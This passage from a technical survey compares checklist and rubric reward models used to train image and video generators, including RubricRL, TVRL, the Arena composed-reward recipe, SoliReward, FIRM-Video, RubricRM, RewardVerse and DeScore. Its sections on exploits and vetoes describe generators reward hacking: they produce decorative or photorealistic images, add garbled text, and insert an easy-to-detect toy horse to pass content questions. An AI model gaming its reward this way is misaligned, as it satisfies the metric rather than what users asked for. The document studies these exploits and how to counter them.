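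Correlation between dimensions also limits how much a developer can change by editing weights. If sharp images usually have good composition too, a higher weight on composition will mostly select the images that already ranked highest. An edit has more effect where two qualities conflict, as motion and steadiness seem to in CogVideoX's clips. The developer then has to decide how much steadiness to give up for more motion. The dominance rule removes the need for that decision by discarding every pair in which one clip scores higher on motion but lower on steadiness.

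## Reinforcement learning against question-based rewards

In the DPO experiments with VisionReward, the generator learned from a fixed set of finished samples. Reinforcement learning keeps scoring new ones, so a weakness in the questions can harm training many more times. The generator may reach the point of passing every question, after which the score no longer distinguishes between its outputs. It may also learn to get "yes" answers in ways that people dislike.

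### When every sample passes

A list of N equally weighted yes-or-no questions can give only N + 1 different scores. With ten questions, an image scores 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Unequal weights allow many more scores, but every image that gets all "yes" answers still receives the same top score.

Training depends on each sample's advantage, a number that sets how strongly to push the generator towards or away from that sample. A common formula takes the sample's reward R_i, subtracts the average R̄ for the group made from the same prompt, and divides by the group's standard deviation s:

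A_i = (R_i − R̄) / s.

Here is what it gives for groups of four images and ten questions:

| Rewards in the group | Advantages |
|---|---|
| 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 | 1.16, 0.39, −0.39, −1.16 |
| 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 0.0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −1.5 |
| 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 0.9 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −1.5 |
| 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The generator learns nothing from the last group. The third group is arguably worse, because training pushes the generator away from an image that fails one question as strongly as from an image that fails all ten. If the VLM answered that one question wrongly, training pushes the generator away from a good image.

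Both problems grow as the generator improves. If each answer is "yes" 90% of the time, independently of the others, all four images get full marks in about 1% of groups. This rises to 13% of groups when 95% of answers are "yes", and to 67% when 99% are. If every image deserves full marks but the VLM wrongly answers "no" 1% of the time, a third of the groups will still change the generator, and those changes will be pure noise.

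### Ten criteria for each prompt

Feng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RubricRL*, trained generators on a reward of this kind. OpenAI's model o4-mini proposes criteria for a prompt in several rounds, with the topics in a different order each time, and then picks the ten most important. During training it gives each image a 1 or a 0 on each criterion, and the reward is the plain average. (The abstract mentions weights that adapt to the prompt, but the formula has none. Only the choice of criteria adapts.)

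The team compared this with six other rewards: CLIPScore, HPSv2, UnifiedReward, LLaVA-Reward, and two fixed mixtures of several measures. They used two diffusion models and two generators that build an image piece by piece, as a language model builds a sentence. The table gives the overall scores on two tests of how well images follow prompts.

| Generator | GenEval: before | Best other reward | RubricRL | DPG-Bench: before | Best other reward | RubricRL |
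|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi3 (3.8B) | 76.2 | 80.9 | 84.7 | 81.3 | 84.9 | 86.1 |
| Qwen2.5 (0.5B) | 52.4 | 57.3 | 60.1 | 78.0 | 80.2 | 81.4 |
| Qwen-Image | 84.1 | 85.4 | 90.9 | 82.4 | 86.0 | 86.2 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 81.2 | 85.2 | 89.7 | 64.0 | 66.7 | 67.7 |

RubricRL did best in every case, but the comparison favors it. Its instructions for choosing the ten criteria reserve six or seven for what GenEval measures and the rest for qualities they associate with DPG-Bench. The other rewards didn't have this advantage. In a separate study with 100 prompts, people also picked RubricRL's images most often, which is better evidence that the gains are real.

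With Phi3, the GenEval result rose from 78.7 with four criteria to 83.3 with eight and 84.7 with ten, then fell to 84.3 with twelve. A short list covers less of the prompt and allows fewer score levels, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects. More levels alone don't seem to be enough, since the result fell to 81.7 when o4-mini gave each criterion a continuous score instead of a 1 or a 0. This may be because small differences between those scores were mostly noise.

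The quality of the judge mattered about as much as the number of criteria. Replacing o4-mini as the judge with Qwen2.5-VL lowered the result to 81.2 for the 32-billion-parameter version and 79.1 for the smallest. Feng and colleagues found that o4-mini agreed with people on 94.8% of judgments but miscounted overlapping objects, especially in poor images. These errors may explain why training raised Phi3's counting score from 45.6 to 61.3 but left the much weaker Qwen2.5 generator's at about 25.

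The criteria can also select images without any training. For each prompt, the team made eight images and kept the four with the highest rubric scores. This gave 79.3 for Phi3, well short of the 84.7 from training, and 59.5 for Qwen2.5, almost as good as the 60.1 from training. Keeping half of the images is mild selection, so keeping only the best one might have narrowed the gap further.

### Tracing an answer to part of a clip

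A single reward for a whole clip doesn't show which part of it earned or lost the points. If the prompt asks for sunglasses and the clip lacks them, training adjusts how the generator draws the sky as well as the face. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Video Reinforcement Learning*, use the questions to direct the update more precisely. The method, TVRL, has three steps:

1. A language model turns the prompt into five yes-or-no checks, and a VLM scores the clip on each. The score is the logarithm of the probability that the VLM gives to the correct answer.
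2. The system computes how much each score would change if each part of each frame changed slightly. Parts with a larger effect get a larger weight, and the weights for each check add up to 1.
3. The average of the five scores determines the clip's advantage. The weights determine how much of the update goes to each region and moment.

Because TVRL uses the VLM's probabilities rather than its yes-or-no answers, two clips that pass all five checks usually get different scores.

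The update still has the same direction for all five checks. If a clip lacks the sunglasses but beats its group on average, training reinforces the region where the sunglasses should be. The weights also reflect only what the VLM's answer is sensitive to, which isn't necessarily what caused the fault.

The team trained the video generator HunyuanVideo-1.5 with four reward models, each with and without this routing. Without this training, the generator scored 54.1 on the VBench-2.0 benchmark.

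| Reward | Ordinary training | With routing |
|---|---|---|
| VideoReward | 54.2 | 55.5 |
| VideoScore2 | 54.7 | 56.0 |
| UnifiedReward 2.0 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| Five questions, answered by Qwen3.5-9B | 54.5 | 57.7 |

With ordinary training, question-based rewards did no better than the other rewards. Using the questions to direct the update helped more, probably because each weight map then corresponds to one requirement. Shuffling the weights lowered the result to 53.7, and taking them from DINOv2, a vision network that doesn't use the questions, gave 55.5.

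When a weak judge, Qwen's 0.8-billion-parameter model, answered the questions, training lowered the generator's score to 51.9. The way the generator adds randomness during training also mattered. With the DanceGRPO sampler, the generator scored 50.8 without routing and 53.5 with it, both below its score before training.

Eight annotators compared how well the clips matched their prompts. They preferred TVRL to ordinary training in 36.3% of comparisons, preferred ordinary training in 23.3%, and rated the rest as ties. They preferred TVRL to the untrained generator in 31.3% of comparisons and the untrained generator in 19.2%. The two margins are nearly the same, which suggests that ordinary training on the questions produced little visible improvement. The trained generators had only 100 steps of training, so these results are weak evidence of what longer training would exploit.

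### Combining questions with a preference model

A generator can pass every content question with an ugly picture or score well with a preference model while leaving out half the prompt. *Arena-T2I Hard* measured both effects on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. When the model was trained on HPSv3 alone, its HPSv3 score rose by 33%, but the share of content questions passed fell by about 14%. Training on the questions alone raised that share by 8% but didn't improve the preference scores.

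Training on both PickScore and the questions worked better. On another generator, FLUX.1-dev, the combination raised the share of questions passed by 10.5%, compared with 6.8% for the questions alone. This may be because better-looking images make the requested objects easier to recognize. In a human study of the Stable Diffusion version, people preferred images from the combination to those from the original generator 55.9% of the time, and to those from a generator trained on PickScore alone 56.2% of the time. The paper's overall win rate of 64.1% is higher mainly because it includes a 95.5% win rate over a generator trained on ImageReward.

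The company behind the Arena website developed this into a fuller recipe in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*. The reward has three parts:

- a preference score, from the model trained on about 5 million Arena votes or from PickScore
- the share of "yes" answers to questions about requested content, about 18 per prompt
- the share of "yes" answers to questions about unwanted additions, such as whether the background is plain or the image is free of objects nobody asked for

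Gemini models wrote the questions before training, and Qwen3.6-27B answers them during training.

The team first converts each part to a standardized score z, the number of standard deviations above or below the average for the current batch. It then adds them with equal weights:

R = z_pref + z_content + g × z_unwanted.

The gate g is 1 for some prompts and 0 for others. When every image for a prompt passes the content questions, the preference score still separates them. Standardizing over a batch of 48 prompts, rather than within each group, also avoids magnifying small differences. In the group that scored 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 0.9, the image that failed a question had an advantage of −1.5. If the standard deviation over the whole batch is 0.2, that image is 0.375 units below its group's average.

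The team trained FLUX.2-dev, an image generator with 32 billion parameters. Gemini 3.5 Flash compared the trained model's images with the original's on 1,000 prompts, with each pair shown in both orders, and GPT-5.4 repeated the comparison. The table gives win rates in percent, and the brackets show the preference model used for training.

| Reward | Gemini (Arena) | Gemini (PickScore) | GPT-5.4 (Arena) | GPT-5.4 (PickScore) |
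|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 50.7 | 46.1 | 41.7 | 51.7 |
| Content questions only | 36.6 | 36.6 | 36.7 | 36.7 |
| Preference and content | 58.9 | 57.7 | 55.7 | 53.7 |
| With gated questions on unwanted additions | 64.2 | 58.1 | 56.1 | 61.1 |

Combining preference and content questions beat using either alone in every column. The third part helped less consistently, adding 5.3 points in the first column and 7.4 in the last, but less than half a point in the other two. (The gains of 7.1 and 4.9 points under Gemini given in the paper's text don't match its table.) On 791 prompts from another source, the third part raised the win rate only from 55.6% to 56.3%.

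### How the generator exploited the rewards

When the team trained FLUX.2-dev on a preference model alone, the reward kept rising, but Gemini's judgments of the images soon leveled off and then got worse. The images became more decorative and left out content that the prompts requested. Adding questions to the reward reduced this reward hacking but did not eliminate it.

A generator can also exploit content questions. One prompt asked for children's toys that appear only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. The generator trained on preference and content questions also put a solid wooden toy horse on the table. A solid horse is easier to recognize than one made of steam, so it is more likely to get a "yes" when a question asks whether there are toys. The questions on unwanted additions are meant to remove that advantage.

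Other exploits remained even with those questions. The team examined 205 failures of the best generator trained with all three parts and found two recurring faults, which it treats as exploits of the preference score. Some images contained garbled writing that nobody had asked for, such as random letters on a napkin. Others looked too photorealistic, so a prompt for a storybook illustration in the style of Elsa Beskow produced something like a film still.

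### Gates

A question about unwanted additions is reasonable only if the user wanted nothing added. Someone who asks for a country road in an Impressionist style probably won't mind flowers beside it, but someone who asks for a pixel-art spaceship with no background will mind a background. The gate therefore sets g to 1 only for prompts that Gemini has labeled "strict", which made up 3,140 of the 10,000 training prompts. If added flowers put an image 1.5 standard deviations below average on z_unwanted, the image loses 1.5 points if the prompt is strict and none otherwise.

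Applying these questions to every prompt lowered the win rate under Gemini from 64.2% to 60.5% with the Arena preference model and from 58.1% to 52.0% with PickScore. In one example, this ungated version erased harmless background detail and left a flat white field.

The labels are imperfect. Two of the paper's authors labeled 400 prompts by hand as strict or not strict and agreed with Gemini on 89.5% of them. They disagreed with 20 of Gemini's 120 strict labels, so for roughly one in six prompts labeled strict, the gate may penalize additions that the user would have welcomed.

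### Vetoes

The team added one detector question for the garbled text and another for the photorealism. The text detector checks a single image. The photorealism detector compares the image with one that the original generator made for the same prompt, because style drift is hard to judge from a single image. The photorealism detector runs only when the prompt asks for a style other than photography.

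A detected fault then acts as a veto on the preference score:

z_pref, after the veto = z_pref − v × max(z_pref, 0),

where v is 1 if any detector that applies to the prompt finds its fault, and 0 otherwise. A positive preference score drops to zero, a negative one stays as it is, and an image without the fault gains nothing.

The obvious alternative is to add a fourth term that rewards images without the fault. Suppose the prompt asks for a storybook illustration and 80% of the images in the batch pass the detector. After standardization, a pass scores 0.5 and a failure scores −2. The table shows four hypothetical images.

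| Image | Preference | Content and additions | No safeguard | Added term | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striking, but photorealistic | 1.6 | 0.2 | 1.8 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Attractive illustration | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Dull illustration | −0.8 | 0.7 | −0.1 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| Dull and photorealistic | −0.8 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −2.6 | −0.6 |

Without a safeguard, the photorealistic image scores highest. Both safeguards put the attractive illustration first, but the added term also raises the dull illustration's score by half a point for passing the detector. The generator can therefore increase its reward by learning to pass the detector, including by exploiting the detector's mistakes. A false alarm lowers an image's score by 2.5 points under the added term, but under the veto it lowers the score by at most the image's positive preference score.

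The experiments support this reasoning. Under Gemini, training with the added term gave a win rate of 52.6%, compared with 63.5% for the veto. With PickScore, the win rates were 41.9% and 57.1%. The veto also did better under GPT-5.4 in both cases. Running the detectors on every prompt, including those where they didn't apply, lowered the veto's win rate from 63.5% to 55.9%, but made almost no difference with PickScore.

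But 63.5% is no better than the 64.2% that the team got without detectors. The generator trained with vetoes won more often on faithfulness and clean text, while the one trained without them won more often on composition and style. Averaging the two runs' changes to the network gave 66.0%, or 62.6% with PickScore. Detectors also cover only known faults, so a longer or different run could reveal new ones.

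### What people thought of the results

Gemini and GPT-5.4 are also models, so a generator might score well with them without making images that people like. The team therefore put its generators on the Arena leaderboard, where users vote without knowing which model made each image.

| Generator | Arena rating |
|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev, original | 1132.8 ± 14 |
| FLUX.2-dev, three-part reward | 1190.3 |
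| FLUX.2-dev, average of the runs with and without vetoes | 1202 ± 13 |
| Ideogram 4, original | 1204 ± 4 |
| Ideogram 4, three-part reward | 1224 ± 13 |

On the usual Elo scale, the 69-point gain for FLUX.2-dev means people would choose the trained version about 60% of the time. That rate is lower than Gemini's 66%, but the gain is well outside the margins of error. Most of the gain came from the three-part reward, and the extra 12 points from averaging could be due to chance.

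The gain for Ideogram 4 is smaller, and the automatic judges disagreed about how it came about. With only the preference score and content questions, Gemini gave the trained generator a win rate of 40.1% against the original, while GPT-5.4 gave it 57.9%. Adding the gated questions raised these to 55.3% and 62.3%. (All the Ideogram runs also included a reward for accurate lettering, because training had damaged it.)

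The team ran each experiment with a single random seed and tested only two generators. It also chose the best of five saved versions of each generator using the same 1,000 prompts on which it reports win rates, which inflates those rates somewhat. Nobody checked the content questions by hand, so some may be wrong or ambiguous.

### Score spikes in video reward models

End-to-end video reward models can fail when a generator is optimized against them, even if they rank clips accurately. *SoliReward* traces part of the problem to the training loss. Its reward model is trained on 250,000 clips that people marked as pass or fail, for instance on whether bodies are deformed. The Bradley-Terry loss pushes every passing clip's score above every failing one's, but it doesn't control how scores vary among the passing clips. A few with some irrelevant feature can end up scoring far above the rest,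 and reinforcement learning then steers the generator towards that feature.

The remedy is to include pairs in which both clips pass and treat them as ties. For a score gap of Δ, the loss on such a pair is

−½ log σ(Δ) − ½ log σ(−Δ),

which is lowest at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 at a gap of 2. The team trained the generator HunyuanVideo with both versions of the reward model and with VideoReward's motion-quality score.

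| Reward used in training | Reward model's accuracy (%) | Human fidelity (VBench-2.0) | VideoReward's motion quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.843 | −0.098 |
| VideoReward's motion quality | – | 0.870 | 0.161 |
| SoliReward without ties | 77.6 | 0.869 | 0.172 |
| SoliReward with ties | 78.3 | 0.900 | 0.330 |

Adding ties barely changed the reward model's accuracy but clearly improved the generator trained with it. As with IsoVRM-Q2, accuracy poorly predicted how useful the reward model would be for training a generator. Training on SoliReward raised VideoReward's motion score more than training on that score directly. Both quality measures are automatic, so people might not see the same improvement.

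*SoliReward* also criticizes VisionReward for returning scores that bunch at a few values. The criticism is fair, since VisionReward often gave similar clips the same score. But a checklist also has the advantage that its score can't exceed the total of its weights, so no odd feature can raise it without limit. A generator can still reach the maximum by gaming the checklist, as the wooden horse shows.

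Both *Arena-T2I Hard* and Feng and colleagues trained only image generators, so the evidence for gates, vetoes and questions on unwanted additions is limited to images. Video would be a harder test because the answers are less reliable. In *Arena-T2I Hard*, Qwen3.5-27B matched a human annotator on 91.9% of questions about images, far better than VLMs did on the physics of clips. A veto on stuttering motion, for example, would need a detector that can recognize stuttering.

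## Single-pass reward models trained on checklist judgements

Reinforcement learning with long checklists takes a lot of compute. Each training step in the Arena recipe for FLUX.2-dev uses 48 prompts, with 24 images and about 18 content questions per prompt. That comes to 1,152 images and about 21,000 answers per step, or about two million answers over 100 steps. A reward model that returns only a score would run once per image, or 1,152 times per step.

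Video takes more compute because the VLM may have to process the frames again for every question. If VisionReward answers its 64 video questions one at a time from 24 frames, it processes 1,536 frames to score one six-second clip. Leaving out the 35 questions with a weight of zero reduces this to 696. Developers can reduce the compute further by putting several questions into one run, or by storing and reusing the VLM's internal representation of the frames, but the VLM still has to answer the list of questions for every new clip.

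A bigger saving comes from distillation, which means answering the questions once, in advance, and training a smaller model to reproduce the scores. *FIRM-Video*, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Tencent, applied this to video in August 2026.

### Three ratings for each clip

The full FIRM-Video pipeline rates each clip from 1 to 5 separately on prompt following, the coherence of the world it shows, and picture quality.

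For the prompt rating, the language model Qwen3-32B splits the prompt into yes-or-no questions and gives each an importance m_i from 1 to 5. All clips made from the same prompt share this list. A commercial VLM then receives the frames and the whole list, answers each question and notes the visual evidence. If it can't verify something, the answer counts as "no". With z_i = 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the score is

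s_prompt = Σ m_i z_i / Σ m_i.

One of the team's prompts asks for a little fox and a little bear playing in a forest, with birds on the branches and sunlight through the leaves. Suppose the importance values are 5 for the fox, 5 for the bear, 4 for playing, 3 for the forest, 2 for the birds and 1 for the sunlight. A clip that lacks only the birds scores 18/20 = 0.90, and one that lacks only the playing scores 16/20 = 0.80. Fixed cut-offs turn these scores into ratings. A score of at least 0.35 gets a 2, at least 0.70 a 3 and at least 0.85 a 4, while a 5 requires a perfect score. The clip without birds therefore gets a 4 and the one without playing gets a 3. With equal weights, both would score 0.83 and get a 3.

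The questions about coherence come from the clip itself, so they can cover things the prompt never mentioned. A large VLM first lists the objects and actions it finds, without seeing the prompt, and rates the importance of each. Qwen3-32B then writes questions about each of these targets, such as whether an object keeps its shape or an action looks physically plausible. At this stage it does see the prompt, so that it doesn't treat intended fantasy as a fault. This should avoid the problem VisionReward has with floating islands. Finally, the commercial VLM answers the questions, and here a "yes" means that it found a fault. For each target t, the pipeline computes the share of questions without a fault,

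c_t = 1 − (faults found) / (questions asked),

and then takes a weighted average over the targets:

s_world = Σ α_t c_t / Σ α_t.

The weight α_t is 1, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 or 5, depending on the target's importance.

For picture quality, the commercial VLM goes through a fixed, hand-written list of defects, such as blur, flicker and compression marks, and writes an analysis and a rating directly, without a formula.

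### Averaging over people in a crowd

A busy clip gives the VLM more things to find fault with. If each fault subtracted a fixed number of points, a market scene would usually score lower than a portrait. Averaging over targets prevents this, as these invented clips show. Each person in them gets four questions and equal weight.

| Clip | Faults | Score | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, who fails one question | 1 | 0.75 | 3 |
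| Ten people, three of whom fail one question each | 3 | 0.925 | 5 |
| Ten people, one of whom fails all four questions | 4 | 0.90 | 5 |

The average also stops a target from gaining influence just because the language model wrote more questions about it. But as the last row shows, a clip can contain one completely malformed person and still get the top rating. Only the importance weights guard against this. If the malformed person is the main subject, with a weight of 5, and the other nine each have a weight of 1, the score falls to 9/14 = 0.64 and the rating to 3.

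### From answers to training examples

The team ran this pipeline on 29,348 clips made from 3,012 prompts. For the prompt and coherence ratings, Qwen3-32B turned the answers into a short written analysis that describes what is right and then lists the faults. The rating was already fixed, so the analysis describes the findings that led to it. In VideoScore2's training data, by contrast, a language model sometimes edited the text to fit the rating.

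With three ratings per clip, this produced 88,044 training examples. The team used them to train two VLMs, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3-8B. Each trained model, called FIRM-Video-8B, receives the prompt and eight frames, writes an analysis and then gives a rating, without writing or answering a checklist.

Each of the three ratings needs its own run, although the paper calls this a single pass. Together, the three runs process only 24 frames per clip. The full pipeline needs about five runs for each new clip, some on much larger models. The paper argues that distillation substantially reduces computation but gives no timings.

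### How much accuracy distillation keeps

To test the models, experts rated 250 other clips from 1 to 5 on the same three dimensions. The main measure is mean absolute error, the average distance between a model's rating and the experts' rating. The last row of the table is calculated from the published distribution of expert ratings.

| Rater | Prompt | Coherence | Picture quality | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
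| Full pipeline | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| FIRM-Video-8B, from Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| FIRM-Video-8B, from InternVL3-8B | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B before training | 0.93 | 1.79 | 1.28 | 1.33 |
| GPT-5 | 0.62 | 1.66 | 0.95 | 1.08 |
| Always answering 3 | 0.97 | 1.14 | 1.00 | 1.03 |

The distilled Qwen model is almost as accurate as the pipeline it was distilled from, and the difference of 0.05 could be due to chance. Rating every clip 3 without watching it would give a smaller overall error than GPT-5's, so much of FIRM-Video-8B's advantage over other models must come from using the scale the way the experts do.

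Rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the clips, shows a smaller advantage. The distilled Qwen model reaches 0.69 for the prompt, 0.53 for coherence and 0.51 for picture quality, while GPT-5 reaches 0.74, 0.49 and 0.51. Training clearly helped, since the untrained Qwen model managed only 0.60, 0.29 and 0.34. On MJ-Bench-Video, a separate set of human preferences, training raised the Qwen model's overall result from 21.2 to 27.8, but Gemini-3.1-Pro got 33.1. (A correctly predicted tie earns only half a point there, so these figures aren't comparable with ordinary preference accuracy.)

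These results don't show how much the checklists contributed, because the team didn't train the same 8B model on ratings that the commercial VLM gave without a checklist. In the full pipeline, replacing the importance weights with equal weights left the prompt error at 0.68 and raised the coherence error from 0.80 to 0.86. Weights assigned by a language model therefore seem to help a little at best.

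### Picking one clip out of eight

The team also used the distilled Qwen model for best-of-N selection. Three generators made eight clips per prompt, and VBench scored the clips that each model picked.

| Clip chosen by | LaVie-Base | CogVideoX-2B | Wan2.1-T2V-1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 79.42 | 78.57 | 80.40 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 80.03 | 78.49 | 81.43 |
| InternVL3-8B | 80.45 | 78.35 | 81.70 |
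| VideoScore2 | 79.95 | 78.67 | 81.64 |
| FIRM-Video-8B | 80.72 | 79.68 | 82.36 |

FIRM-Video-8B beat the next-best model each time, by 0.27 to 1.01 points. The largest gains were on specific requests. With LaVie-Base, the score for showing multiple objects rose from 37.7 to 59.0. VBench's motion score fell from 73.6 to 65.3 with CogVideoX-2B and from 62.5 to 59.7 with Wan2.1, but rose slightly with LaVie-Base. Motion also did less well when Xu and colleagues trained CogVideoX with VisionReward.

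These results look better than a user could expect because the team picked a clip separately for each property that VBench measures, taking the one with the highest score on the most relevant FIRM-Video dimension. The clip picked for color could differ from the one picked for flicker. A user who wants a single clip has to combine the three ratings, and since each is a whole number from 1 to 5, several of the eight clips will often tie. The team has not yet used the model to train a generator.

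### A rubric written for each pair of images

FIRM-Video-8B gives up the formula to save time. Kan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RubricRM*, keep a weighted sum and still get the result from one run. Their model receives a prompt and two images and chooses three to five criteria with weights that add up to 100%. It then marks each image from 0 to 4 on every criterion and adds up the weighted marks. One of their examples asks for a flooded cranberry bog in autumn, with geese flying in a V:

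| Criterion | Weight | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested content | 30% | 4 | 2 |
| Realism and detail | 30% | 4 | 1 |
| Composition and looks | 20% | 4 | 1 |
| Logical consistency | 20% | 4 | 0 |
| Weighted total | | 4.00 | 1.10 |

A reader can check the totals and see that no choice of weights would put image B first.

Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the training examples after being told which image people had preferred, and the team discarded any example whose total scores favored the other image. The reward model first learned to imitate 16,835 of these examples. In a second stage, it trained on 15,000 more pairs using Gemini's rubrics, and was rewarded for matching Gemini's score gap between the two images on each criterion. Favoring the wrong image on a criterion cut the reward for that criterion to a tenth.

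The table gives preference accuracy in percent. The last column covers the GenAI-Bench pairs on which three experts all agreed with the original label.

| Model | Multimodal RewardBench 2 | GenAI-Bench | GenAI-Bench, checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | 60.2 | 70.9 | 81.0 |
| UnifiedReward-Flex-8B | 69.2 | 73.4 | 84.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4 | 73.9 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 66.9 | 63.4 | 72.5 |
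| Qwen3.5-9B, trained on preferences only | 66.4 | 71.1 | 80.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained on rubrics | 70.3 | 73.0 | 83.2 |
| RubricRM (9B), after both stages | 72.0 | 74.1 | 84.5 |

RubricRM beats the other specialized reward models, though its small lead over UnifiedReward-Flex could be due to chance. A comparison of two versions of Qwen3.5-9B trained on the same preference pairs is more informative. The version with rubrics is 1.9 to 3.9 points more accurate, so writing out criteria doesn't have to reduce accuracy. However, only that version was also trained on Gemini's judgments. The experiment also doesn't compare rubrics with a scoring head, because the version without rubrics just names the winner.

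A separate version of RubricRM, trained on 30,695 pairs, judges edited images. Rubrics helped in five of six comparisons on edited images. In the sixth, the smaller 4B model scored higher when it learned from preferences alone (85.4%) than when it used rubrics (83.3%).

The rubrics are less stable than a fixed list. When Kan and colleagues generated five rubrics for the same input, the weights of matching criteria differed by 0.10 on average. They call this difference small, but a typical weight is only about 0.26, since the training rubrics have about four criteria each. The model also receives both images before it picks the criteria, so it could choose criteria that suit the image it already favors.

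### A rubric written before the clip

RewardVerse, the video reward model from Tang and colleagues, rules out that kind of bias by writing its rubric from the prompt and the aspect to be judged, without access to the clip. Developers can then reuse the rubric for every clip made from that prompt, so 24 clips need one run to write the rubric and 24 to score them. Each additional aspect needs another rubric run and another 24 scoring runs.

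The score is a weighted sum over the rubric's five themes, each of which comes with tips on what to look for. To rate a clip on a theme, the system doesn't use the digit the model would write. It takes the probabilities of the digits 1 to 5 and computes the average,

c_k = Σ v × P(v), for v = 1 to 5.

If the model gives "4" a probability of 0.6 and "5" a probability of 0.4, the theme scores 4.4.

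This addresses a problem that Tang and colleagues call scalar drift, in which scores bunch together or shift with the wording of the instructions. When they asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B for a single written score, it gave 240 clips an average of 4.75 out of 5, while people gave them an average of 3.65.

Training on 480 preference pairs then adjusts both the rubrics and the scoring. A rubric earns more reward when it puts the preferred clip further ahead. If the scoring were trained the same way, the model could raise its reward simply by exaggerating every gap. In the joint training, the scoring therefore learns only from a calibration loss,

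|(predicted gap) − (human gap)| / 4.

If people rated two clips 4 and 3, predicted scores of 4.2 and 3.9 give a loss of 0.175, while predicted scores of 5 and 1 give a loss of 0.75. Training reduced the average overestimate to 0.16 points, from 0.61 when the same model used its own untrained rubrics.

On the ten EvalVerse aspects that every tested model could score, RewardVerse had an average correlation of 0.55 with human marks. The next-best model, the image-quality scorer Q-Scorer, reached 0.47, and VideoScore2 reached 0.43. RewardVerse's lead over VideoScore2 was much smaller in rank correlation, at 0.446 against 0.427. RewardVerse had also been trained on pairs covering these aspects, while the other models gave broader scores that the team had to match to the aspects.

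RewardVerse wasn't trained on VideoGen-RewardBench, where it picked the preferred clip 66.0% of the time for visual quality and 62.3% of the time for matching the prompt, excluding ties. It scored higher than VisionReward but about ten points lower than VideoReward, whose training data defines that benchmark.

The team also trained the generator Wan-2.2-A14B to improve visual quality, separately with each reward model. Training with RewardVerse raised VBench's imaging score from 0.640 to 0.653 and the average of three text-related scores from 0.428 to 0.446. Training with VideoReward raised the imaging score to 0.648 but lowered the text average to 0.392. This suggests that RewardVerse did less damage to qualities outside the reward, but the evidence is one run per reward model, scored automatically on clips of 17 frames.

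### Reasoning followed by a scoring head

In DeScore, Wang and colleagues keep the written analysis but use a scoring head to produce the final score. The model, based on Qwen3-VL-8B, describes what the prompt calls for and what the clip shows, then gives marks of 0, 1 or 2 for subject, movement, camera, environment and style. The scoring head computes the reward from an internal representation of the clip, the prompt and the analysis together, rather than by adding up the marks.

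The team trained the model on 22,000 preference pairs, first with the Bradley-Terry loss and then with reinforcement learning. In the second stage, reinforcement learning improved the analysis while the Bradley-Terry loss kept adjusting the score. The table gives preference accuracy in percent, excluding ties on the two public benchmarks. For VideoGen-RewardBench, it shows accuracy in judging which video better matches the prompt.

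| Version | Team's own test pairs | GenAI-Bench | VideoGen-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage, no analysis | 58.8 | 58.5 | 58.9 |
| First stage, with analysis | 61.5 | 63.6 | 65.4 |
| First stage, analysis randomly deleted in training | 65.6 | 68.5 | 67.2 |
| Both stages | 73.4 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| VideoReward | 64.2 | 72.8 | 72.2 |

With the same VLM and preference pairs, adding the analysis raised accuracy by 2.7 to 6.5 points. The version without the analysis is similar in design to VideoReward, which did much better with 182,000 pairs. Written analysis may therefore matter most when preference data are scarce.

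DeScore may still take a lot of compute to run. During reinforcement learning, longer analyses earned more reward, up to a length of 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words), while a yes-or-no answer takes about one token. DeScore processes the frames only once or twice, but it may write far more than a VLM that answers a long checklist.

### What a user can still check and change

The models differ in how much of the checklist's transparency they keep:

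| Model | Score follows from the stated findings by a formula | User can change a weight without retraining | Published test of edited findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIRM-Video, full pipeline | yes, except picture quality | yes, except picture quality | none, but the formulas give the effect |
| FIRM-Video-8B | no | no | none |
| RubricRM | yes, from the marks | yes | none |
| RewardVerse | yes, from the theme scores | yes | none |
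| DeScore | no | no | none |

Even where the score is still a sum, the sum explains less than VisionReward's does. RubricRM's mark of 1 out of 4 for "realism and detail" combines judgments about the berries' texture and the geese's wings, and no rule connects those judgments to the mark. Kan and colleagues warn against treating the rubrics as guaranteed causal explanations. RewardVerse's scorer returns only five numbers for a clip, so a user can see that a theme scored 3.2 but not which fault lowered it.

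Changing a weight is also harder than editing VisionReward's fixed list, because both models generate new weights for each prompt. A developer who wants lettering to count for more would need a rule, such as doubling the weight of any criterion that mentions it. With FIRM-Video-8B, the developer could recompute the ratings from the pipeline's stored answers without asking the questions again, but would then have to rewrite the analyses and retrain the model.

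DeScore's analysis is the hardest to rely on as an explanation, because the score can stay accurate when the analysis is flawed. Wang and colleagues consider this an advantage and call it error tolerance. They also examined which parts of the input the scoring head draws on most, and found that with random deletion in training, it drew on both the clip and the text. This doesn't show how changing a particular sentence would affect the score.

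A direct test would be to stop FIRM-Video-8B just before it gives its rating, change one finding in the analysis, and let it finish. For the fox and the bear, one could change "no birds are visible" to "birds sit on the branches". With the invented weights, the pipeline's formula predicts that this edit would raise the rating from 4 to 5. If the model's ratings usually changed as the formula predicts, users could treat the analysis as the basis of the rating. If they rarely changed, the model would be rating the clip mainly from the frames, and correcting an error in the analysis would usually leave the rating the same.
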